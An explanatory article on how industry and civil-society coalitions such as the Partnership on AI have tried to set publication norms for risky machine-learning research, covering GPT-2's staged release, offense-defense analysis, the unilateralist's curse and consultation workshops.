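# Industry and Civil-Society Coalitions for Publication Norms in Machine-Learning Research

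## What a publication norm is and how coalitions came to write them

A publication norm is a shared expectation among researchers about when, how and to whom they make their work available. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, the norm has long been to publish openly and quickly. But some results, such as a method for forging video or a program that writes convincing propaganda, can do harm once their details are public. Since 2019, groups of companies, universities and non-profit organisations have tried to agree on how researchers should review and release such results. A central example is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members come from industry, universities and civil society. It took up the question in 2019 and issued six recommendations in 2021.

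*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI white paper that sets out those recommendations, uses "publication" to cover preprints, blog posts and open-source code as well as peer-reviewed articles. Trained models also belong on this list. The Partnership on AI's project page describes the parts of a machine-learning project that researchers can release or withhold separately. They can share the insight in papers and talks, in as much detail as they choose. They can also release the training data, without which an outsider may struggle to build an equally capable system. Code that trains a model on one graphics processor is less useful to a malicious user than code that scales easily to hundreds. The trained model is essentially a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model without paying to train it. Researchers can also keep all of this private and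 let outsiders send queries through an interface, whose use they can limit.

Arguments about publication norms often go wrong because people have different concerns in mind: research integrity, research ethics, or downstream consequences. Publication norms, as discussed here, are mostly about downstream consequences. In a study of face recognition, research integrity concerns whether the researchers reported honestly, without inventing data, and gave enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. Research ethics concerns how they carried out the study, such as whether the people in the photographs agreed to their use. Downstream consequences are the effects on society once somebody applies the work, such as a government using the improved method to watch a vulnerable minority. An honest study with consenting subjects can still have that effect, and the committees that review American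 research on human subjects would generally not stop it, because they look at risks to the participants.

The white paper draws these distinctions in an appendix, though it says the terms are not settled. Confusion over them had already caused trouble in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asked authors for a "broader impact statement", a passage on the possible effects of their work on society. Some authors took this as a request to list benefits, others to list harms, and still others thought it also covered integrity and ethics.

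### Openness as the default

Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, describes a norm of openness that early leaders of machine learning deliberately created so that others could evaluate each advance and the field could progress. Researchers switched to open-access publishing despite considerable pressure to stay with closed academic journals, and the Partnership on AI counts the switch among the field's major successes.

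Open publication lets authors get corrections from strangers, lets others repeat the experiments, and lets newcomers learn from the results without belonging to a rich laboratory. It also helps with defense, since people who want to detect forged video or machine-written spam need to study the systems that produce it. For these reasons, the Partnership expects that publishing as openly as possible is the responsible course in most cases. A coalition that writes publication norms is therefore writing exceptions to a rule of openness that it wants to keep, and it has to consider how those exceptions might weaken the rule.

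Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early call for such exceptions in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors included academics from Oxford and Cambridge, staff of the AI laboratory OpenAI, and people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They treated AI as a dual-use technology, meaning that people can use the same knowledge for good or harm, and urged researchers to let that influence their norms. They proposed, among other measures, pre-publication review, an assessment of possible harms before release that can change what researchers release. They wanted the field to start with "technical areas of special concern" but presented review as an idea to explore, and nobody had yet tried it on a prominent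 result.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had all helped write the report, supplied the test case a year later. They also helped write OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2 on 14 February. OpenAI had trained this language model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose. But it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable.

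The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for sampling text from it, but withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that some other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped to give the field time to discuss the implications while few organisations had such a system.

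In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it said it would publish the models in order of size and study the effects of each before releasing the next. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the original stance, which seems fair. OpenAI released the last model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*, 2019).

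| Date in 2019 | Size of model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a first tool for detecting the model's text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detection model and an updated report |

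(OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models while keeping them private. This was an early case of managed access, in which only applicants whom the owner has checked can use sensitive material. The terms appear in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). A partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The terms tightly limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited. The negotiations were slow, and the report recommends a system that would check researchers once and then give them access to several models.

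The partners produced evidence relevant to the next release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is sound within limits, but it makes each release easier to justify than the one before, because once a laboratory has released its second-best model, the extra harm from releasing the best one will often look small.

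The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, a rate the company judged too low to rely on the detector alone. But OpenAI had also watched online forums for months and found people discussing misuse, with no sign that anyone was building a tool for it. This is decent evidence about amateurs but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, weak evidence about governments or skilled criminal groups.

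### The reaction, the imitators and the copies

Reactions to the February announcement split largely by profession. According to a review of the year by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the announcement as a bid for media attention and felt that withholding the model made the work harder to replicate and verify. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to begin a norm, even if this particular model was not especially risky. Critics joked that the company should rename itself "ClosedAI". The online magazine The Gradient published both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for release, and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that weighing misuse was the only sustainable way to do AI research. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai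 made a case for publishing in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), but declined to say whether OpenAI should have done so.

Crootof, a law professor, was sympathetic to OpenAI, having co-written the 2018 report and commented on a draft of the company's post. But she raised the "pretext problem", an objection people have made to such decisions ever since. A company can overstate a danger to keep something it would rather not share. She argued that the company should at least disclose what the system can do and why it is holding back, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible.

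Several groups followed OpenAI's lead. In May, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington presented GROVER, a model that writes fake news articles, which they had built to study how to detect them. They initially withheld the largest version from the public but gave other researchers early access. Crootof writes that OpenAI's argument was part of their reason. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, held back some of its internal models. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, explaining that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. It was thus using OpenAI's timetable as a standard, though it had no part in setting it. Salesforce published its model CTRL with an analysis of its possible effects on society.

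It was much less clear whether the norm could bind people outside the established laboratories. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would release it on 1 July unless someone convinced him that he was wrong. Google had given him free computing time, and he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reprints much of Leahy's reasoning, Clark and two of GPT-2's developers talked with him for an hour, which left him better informed about the dangers but still unconvinced. He dropped the plan after speaking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. Leahy now thought that GPT-2 itself mattered less than the habits researchers formed. Somebody would eventually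 build something truly dangerous, and researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns before that happened.

Leahy's copy was weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had released, so his decision not to release it kept little or nothing dangerous off the internet. In an *Addendum* he argued that even a poor copy might save someone computing time in building a better one, and that releasing it would undercut his message. One commenter on LessWrong called the gesture purely symbolic, which was more or less true, but a norm consists largely of such gestures. An argument about precedent persuaded Leahy after an hour on the model's risks had not changed his mind.

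By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model, and it concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". That same month, however, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling trained a full-size model of 1.5 billion parameters and put it online, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. Google again provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students adapted code that the GROVER team had published, which shows that a laboratory gains little by withholding a model if another group releases the means to train one. They argued that anyone determined enough could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. They had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical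 questions, without success, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately after his public announcement.

From then on, anyone could download a model that scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the tests the students ran. OpenAI withheld its own model for over two more months. By November, the delay served mostly to establish a publication norm. OpenAI acknowledged that month that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

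Opinion on the episode remained divided. Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that delay does not solve the problem, because well-funded actors acquire the technology anyway. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some still recommended staged release, and cites as a warning the 2022 leak of Stable Diffusion's weights, 12 days after the image generator's makers first offered it through a hosted service. Training also became cheaper, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the price of training a comparable model at around $20. Withholding a model that others can copy delays its spread by months at best, so it makes sense only if someone can use that time.

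### The Partnership on AI and other kinds of body

One use for them was to find out whether other laboratories would accept a common rule. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI co-hosted a dinner on the subject in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Member companies and charitable foundations fund it. To address worries about its independence, the founders promised outsiders as many board seats as the companies would have.

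The white paper's acknowledgments name people from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI, academics from Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and staff of advocacy groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Partnership on AI adds that the text does not represent the views of any specific member, so a company whose employees helped write the recommendations had not committed to following them.

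The Partnership on AI took up the question partly because machine learning could not simply copy the answers of older fields. Computer security has coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. But if the discovery is a way to make realistic fake video, the weakness lies in human eyesight, and there is nobody to warn. The Partnership also saw that laboratories acting alone could undermine one another's precautions. One might delay a system while it worked on safeguards, only for a competitor to launch its own version without any. A conference that requires authors to share all their data might reject a team that withheld some for safety. The Partnership thought that a body whose members included companies, academics and advocates would be a good place to resolve such conflicts. Solaiman and colleagues report that by November 2019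 some members were already trying out processes based on the project, and they count Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL among the results.

The Partnership is a multi-stakeholder coalition, a standing body in which companies, universities and civil-society organisations work on a common problem. Companies can also organise among themselves, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did when they founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Only firms that develop the most advanced models can join. In 2019, OpenAI had found it awkward to discuss proprietary systems with groups that had replicated GPT-2, and often did not know whom to approach. A small group of companies can avoid such problems by agreeing on contacts and confidentiality, but outside researchers and the people a release might harm have no vote in such a group.

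Researchers and civil-society groups can also press for a norm through open letters and boycotts, without a standing body. In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a planned journal that would charge its readers. A campaign like this needs little money and can form in days, but it has no staff to draft guidance or check who follows it. The journal started anyway the next year, and one of its editors, Liesbeth Venema, later contributed to the Partnership's white paper.

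## Deciding whether a risky result needs a rule shared by many laboratories

Withholding research has drawbacks even when it works, so before drafting a rule, a coalition should establish that publishing that kind of result would do more harm than good. It should then ask whether laboratories could safely make that decision separately. A careful review by one laboratory may be enough if no other can produce the result, and a shared rule is for results that several laboratories could publish.

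### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to stop them. The comparison leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a publication that does badly on this test may still be worthwhile.

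Publishing a program that imitates a particular person's voice, for example, helps fraudsters only if they can use it and could not have invented it themselves or got it from one another. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and skills that few criminals have. People skilled enough to apply the method but not to discover it gain the most, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the laboratory releases. The scientific idea mostly helps strong groups that had nearly worked it out. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones can write their own from the paper, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one.

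Publication also helps defenders less if they would have made the discovery, or known of the threat, without it. Its value to them depends too on how many people will start work on a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can repair it for all users at once, but physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and acknowledged that no simple and complete remedy existed short of giving up master keys. Some knowledge, such as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, hardly helps defenders at all.

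Software bugs do well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Bugs are also common enough that attackers may well find them unaided. Many researchers who argued for openness after GPT-2 borrowed their reasoning from software security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, cited that field when he justified the full release of his team's language model.

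Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy is weak because AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals have already used generated speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms. Forgers can also learn to evade a detector. When GROVER's developers filtered its generated fake news through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them.

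They add that defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which would probably discover the insight anyway and so gain little from its publication. This is true of Facebook, their example, but much less true of a small newspaper or a bank's customers. They tentatively expect publication to make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

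Software has since become a less reassuring comparison. A patch protects only those who have installed it, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Doing this used to take scarce expertise. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox patches, and 8 more from 21 Windows kernel patches. The slowest Windows attack took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), while companies often need to test a patch or schedule downtime before installing it. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a similar result for GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into attacks costing roughly $1,000 each.

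The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that the usual 90-day wait before disclosing a bug rests on outdated assumptions, including that the person who found the bug is probably the only one who knows about it. This narrows the gap between software and AI, but only because disclosing software flaws has become riskier. It also suggests that AI is widening the Goldilocks zone, since people with less skill can now use what others publish.

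### What people disagree about

Researchers who accept this way of weighing a result may still reach opposite conclusions. In the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, one principle calls for restricting access when misuse is likely and would endanger the public, while another calls for keeping AI research open to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, accept that some people value openness for its own sake, but suspect that most disputes come from more specific beliefs.

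People disagree about the risks, since openness can help criminals and secrecy can concentrate control of AI in a few rich laboratories and countries. They also disagree about whether restrictions work, because another group may release the same thing anyway. Their expectations about the future differ too, and someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has a reason to practise restraint on harmless ones, which is roughly why Connor Leahy shelved his copy of GPT-2. It helps a coalition to find out which of these beliefs divides its members, because evidence can settle some arguments about whether restrictions work but will do little to resolve a dispute over values.

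In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe a survey of 20 AI researchers after a dinner that the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held in March 2019. The researchers were split between openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing only within trusted circles. But there was a consensus that if the field did restrict publication, laboratories should follow a common standard instead of each designing its own. The sample was small and, as Leibowicz et al. admit, unscientific, but there is a good theoretical argument for preferring a common standard.

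### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the action, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When the action is harmful, whether it is taken depends on the member who overestimates its value most. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the goods.

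If each of *N* laboratories decides alone whether to publish a harmful result, and each has an independent probability *p* of mistakenly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For five laboratories, each with a 10 per cent chance of error, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If the five instead vote and abide by the majority, they publish the result only when three or more make the same mistake, which happens about 0.9 per cent of the time.

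Laboratories should not each have a veto, because one mistaken judgement could then block a beneficial result. Suppose the result is beneficial, and each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of judging it harmful. If any one of them can block publication, the result goes unpublished 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same problem in reverse, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. The table extends the illustration to every possible voting rule.

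| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may publish) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 (anyone may veto) | 0.001% | 41% |

A coalition that fears a harmful release much more than a lost benefit could require four approvals, but this would block about one good result in twelve.

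These figures assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for people who read the same papers and move between the same employers. If all five always share one judgement, the chance of error is 10 per cent under every rule, so a vote doesn't help. If they share a judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, a harmful result is published 25 per cent of the time without a vote and 5 per cent with one. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than with fully independent mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a newer way for errors to become correlated, in which many decision-makers first consult the same few language models. This happens only if the models make similar errors and people adopt them. A coalition may therefore gain more from adding one judge with a different background than several who think alike.

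The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* accepts the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but points out that it applies to people who act on their first impression. A more thoughtful laboratory would realise that its decision matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others have presumably all judged the result harmful, so it should doubt its own view. But if every laboratory reasons like this and stays silent, the silence reveals nothing about what the others think, and each laboratory again has only its own judgement to rely on. The post proposes that researchers with a favourable impression publish only some of the time.

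In its example, 15 researchers each judge a paper correctly 75 per cent of the time, and those with a favourable impression publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. If good and harmful papers are equally likely beforehand, a harmful paper is then published about 43 per cent of the time. That is lower than the 99 per cent that would result if everyone acted on first impressions, but deciding together by majority vote would reduce it to less than 2 per cent.

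In 2018 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, despite microbiologists' fears that it could help someone recreate smallpox. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. We can't be sure, because an unpopular decision to publish may still be right.

A coalition also has to decide who should vote. The obvious voters are the laboratories able to publish the result, which are often easy to identify. But Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting the vote to them excludes anyone who judged a line of work too dangerous and never developed the ability to do it, which tilts the vote towards enthusiasts. It also excludes the people whom the result might harm. A laboratory that intends to publish whatever the outcome has a weak claim to a vote, because it is not giving up any freedom as the others are. These are reasons to include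 civil-society groups and to ask laboratories to commit to following the outcome before they vote.

### When careful laboratories lose out

The curse arises among people who all want the common good. Laboratories also compete for customers, staff and credit, and the Partnership on AI drew up a list of eight hypothetical coordination failures in which such pressures loom large. In five of them, a careful researcher or laboratory pays a price for its care. Besides the competitor that launches first and the conference that insists on seeing all the data, the list includes these:

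- A team discovers a danger halfway through a project, but its funding depends on publishing everything.
- A talented young researcher chooses an employer with no review process, because publishing freely is better for a career.
- A researcher keeps a discovery private for fear of misuse and loses the credit for it.

To solve these problems, the competitor, the conference, the funder and the other employers would have to change what they do, and better judgement inside the laboratory would not make them. A shared rule would be worth having even if every laboratory judged risks perfectly, because it would place the same burden on all of them.

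Two more cases on the list are plain mistakes. In one, an organisation publishes the parts of its work that it considers safe, and a student reconstructs the rest. In the other, a researcher assesses a project and overlooks an obvious way it could harm a vulnerable community. A second opinion might prevent either mistake, but a laboratory can get a second opinion without a coalition. In the eighth case, a company uses a restrictive release policy to protect its intellectual property, and a shared rule could make this easier to do.

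### How long withholding lasts

A coalition can bind only its members, and outsiders may find the same result. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggest treating a decision not to publish as a delay and asking what people could do in the meantime.

The delay gained by withholding a result depends on how many laboratories agree to withhold it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one laboratory withholds a result that four rivals are pursuing independently. Each rival would find it at a rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average, and would publish at once. Their combined rate is 2 a year, so the first publication comes after six months on average. If one rival joins the agreement, the average rises to eight months. It rises to a year if two join and to two years if three do. Each rival that joins adds more delay than the one before, so an agreement that leaves out even a few capable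 laboratories loses much of its value.

The average can also mislead. If defenders need a full year to prepare, their chance of getting it is only 14 per cent with four rivals outside the agreement, and 37 per cent with two. The model may also overstate the benefit of secrecy, because it leaves out the possibility that news of a result's existence will encourage rivals to look for it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a laboratory should not justify publishing a risky result by saying that someone else will soon publish it. They want the laboratory to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good question for coalition members to ask about one another. But laboratories outside the coalition have not agreed to its rules, and a coalition that ignores them will overestimate how much time it can gain.

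AI developers have taken from months to about two years to match a leading model. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and it took 23 months for anyone to openly release an equally good one. The lag for open models is now shorter. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and its October figure for cyber capabilities was six to seven months. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with private data. These are lags in general ability, so they are only a rough guide to how long a particular method would stay secret.

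Withholding also slows some groups more than others. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that access to GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months on building a large model, but Meta only about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, ranging up to six months for EleutherAI and six weeks for Meta. Still, the pattern fits the Goldilocks zone, and it means secrecy is more useful against modestly skilled criminals than against a government with its own researchers.

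### Objections to a shared rule

Secrecy keeps out people who could find errors or build defences. The Partnership on AI warns of intellectual bubbles and groupthink, and its white paper adds that a review can create a false sense of security if it misses something important. The usual reply is to restrict only rare cases and give defenders private access. That answers part of the objection, but anyone can claim to be a defender, checking those claims takes work, and the checkers may face accusations of gatekeeping. It is also hard to find the right defenders without revealing that a threat exists. The case for openness is much stronger when a coalition cannot name people who would use a delay to build defences.

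*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a broader objection, that people who act without permission have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues take this seriously. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight.

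This last reply implies that the answer varies by field. Machine learning has long rewarded fast publication, so there was little excess caution for the curse to offset. Where companies already keep results private for commercial reasons, a rule of restraint could worsen an existing bias toward secrecy. Ellsberg's case also suggests limiting any rule to technical details that help attackers, so that researchers remain free to tell the public that a danger exists.

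Large companies may benefit most from a shared rule. They can afford elaborate reviews that small laboratories cannot, and restricting publication leaves more of the knowledge with them. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede that better coordination can strengthen groups that are already too powerful. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, whom society would rather see quarrel. Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that established processes and institutions could give decisions legitimacy and reduce the concentration of power. This is plausible only if outsiders can see the evidence and influence the decision. Even then, a company gains a head start if the rule restricts publication but lets it sell products based on the withheld result.

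The same companies may present ordinary commercial secrecy as safety, which Crootof called the "pretext problem" in 2019. The white paper acknowledges that legitimate caution is difficult to distinguish from protecting valuable technology. Whittlestone and Ovadya again favor a shared process, in which a company would have to justify itself to others instead of judging its own motives alone. But if the others are competitors who would also like to publish less, their errors will all favor secrecy, and five votes may be little better than one. Some votes should therefore go to people who gain nothing from secrecy.

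## Convening researchers: whom to invite and what to ask them

A coalition that wants a shared rule has to find out what researchers would accept and what they know that its staff do not. In the two years before its 2021 white paper, the Partnership on AI held a dinner with role-play, two public workshops, a day of panels and papers at NeurIPS, and several small private consultations. It also put a questionnaire online. None of this produced a representative sample of the field, so the events are better judged by who attended and what problems they raised.

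### The dinner of March 2019

A few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership and OpenAI asked their dinner guests to act as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. The company had made an advance with possible malicious uses, and the panel had to decide whether to publish it. Leibowicz and colleagues describe the advance as consisting of a research paper, code, training data and a trained model. Some groups considered a breakthrough in video generation, while others considered automated detection of software vulnerabilities or models for conversation and reading comprehension. One of the Partnership's working groups also ran the simulation at one of its own meetings.

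The cases were well chosen because defenders can repair flawed software much more easily than they can restore the public's trust in video. A group that discussed only one of these cases might mistake its conclusions for a general rule.

Participants wanted to know how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and whether it would come from organisations or individuals. They also asked what would be lost by waiting. Many thought it easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it, since a laboratory might do better to drop an idea than to spend heavily on it and then not publish. Several added that large developments are hard to keep secret, and that leaks sometimes push an organisation to publish before it is ready. That last remark seems to come from experience, which people are more likely to share when debating a concrete case than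 when answering multiple-choice questions.

The exercise had two gaps. The imaginary company had already finished its work, so participants couldn't test the advice about acting early. Each panel also decided for a single company, so participants could discuss competitors but never had to respond to one. An organiser who repeats the simulation could give the same advance to five tables, forbid them to confer, and allow any table to publish. This would demonstrate the unilateralist's curse if four tables declined and one published.

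Twenty researchers then answered the short poll, in which they split between openness, review before publication and sharing within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues do not report how many chose each option. If seven of the 20 chose review, the true share among all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 59 per cent, even if the 20 were a random sample. They were instead guests at a dinner co-hosted by the company whose decision was in dispute, and they had spent part of the evening playing the role of reviewers.

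The options also overlap, because someone can favour openness in almost all cases and still want a review to find the exceptions, which is roughly the Partnership's own position. The agreement that any restrictions should be standardised is firmer evidence, because 20 people rarely agree by chance. It shows support for a common standard but is little evidence of support for restriction, since a researcher who opposed every restriction could still prefer one set of rules to a dozen.

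### Two public workshops in May 2020

On 13 and 20 May 2020 the Partnership held public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research body that had gathered a community of people interested in AI ethics. The institute wrote up the results as a submission to the Partnership. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) contains six recommendations:

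- Give authors and editors tools for deciding what to publish, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, and keep a record of papers rejected as too risky.
- Allow longer papers, so that researchers can report results that came to nothing.
- Build a network of peers who assess the benefits and risks of new models.
- Require broader impact statements at all conferences and journals, as NeurIPS had just begun to do.
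- Have researchers publish the results they expect, including social effects, before they start.
- Add questions about risk to ordinary peer review, and demand more of riskier papers.

It is hard to know how much support any of these had. The institute based the document on its staff's own analysis, "supplemented by workshop contributions", without separating the two, and it did not report how many people attended. A note-taker could have recorded what sort of participant raised each proposal and what sort objected. Without such a record, a coalition cannot tell whether an idea was popular or only its author liked it.

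The proposals also have different aims. Longer papers would improve research integrity but do little about misuse. The network of peers is more relevant to misuse. The institute suggested borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Reviewers would consider a model from the position of realistic fictional people with different advantages and disadvantages. This exercise requires almost no resources, but reviewers can only imagine harms they have some inkling of, and the institute said it should not replace efforts to make the field more diverse.

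The institute sketched a scoring system for peer review. Organisers would list possible risks and weight each by how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer would score the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply the scores by the weights and add up the results. If the average across reviewers exceeded a set number, the paper could be rejected, sent to outside experts or published under stricter conditions.

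Averaging the reviewers' totals can hide a grave risk that only one of them notices. Suppose a paper's only risk is a grave one with a weight of 10. One of three reviewers gives it a likelihood of 4, and the other two miss it. The totals are 40, 0 and 0, and the average is about 13. Another paper has five minor risks, each with a weight of 1, and all three reviewers give each risk a 3, for an average of 15. A threshold of 14 would stop the paper with the minor risks and let the dangerous one through. Organisers could use the highest total instead, but that would give a single reviewer something close to a veto. The institute recognised that its system might pass a risky model as safe, and proposed that publishers track their false positives and adjust as they go. But false positives are harmless papers that the system stops, so tracking them would not reveal the dangerous ones it let through.

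To guard against discrimination, the institute also wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for rejecting them. This would be good practice for most papers, but listing those rejected as dangerous would help people find dangerous ideas. That makes the list an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The Partnership on AI later noticed the same problem with authors' own accounts of how others could misuse their work, and suggested that authors show reviewers the full discussion and redact parts of it before publication. A publisher could treat rejections similarly, giving the full reasons to an appeals committee and only the totals to the public.

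The institute listed seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms, though it gave reasons to discount most of them. One was a "black market" in which researchers release rejected work by other routes, without peer scrutiny. The institute thought this unlikely because careers depend on reputable journals and conferences. That seems too confident for machine learning, where researchers also earn credit for code and preprints. In 2019, for example, two students put a full-size copy of GPT-2 online without going through a journal. The institute's worry about newcomers is more persuasive. Researchers in countries where AI research is just beginning may break norms that nobody has told them about, so they would have been useful to consult.

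### The NeurIPS workshop of December 2020

The Partnership's largest event took place online on 12 December 2020, as part of NeurIPS. Rosie Campbell, who led the Partnership's publication-norms project, organised it with Carolyn Ashurst of Oxford, Deborah Raji of Mozilla, Solon Barocas of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The timing was good because NeurIPS had just required broader impact statements for the first time, so thousands of authors had been made to think about the subject, and many had complaints.

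Campbell (2021), in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, explains that researchers had already argued about the statements on social media, where the format did not favour productive disagreement. The organisers therefore gave most of the day to six one-hour panels, during which attendees could comment and ask questions by text chat. One panel took language models as a case study and brought together Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Bryan McCann, formerly of Salesforce. In 2019, Salesforce had released its model in full while OpenAI was still withholding its largest one. A coalition that wants a real argument might invite people who have faced the same choice and decided differently.

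But panellists spoke under their own names and on video. People in that position tend to defend considered views and are less likely to admit that a leak forced their decision. The private dinner was probably a better place to hear about failures.

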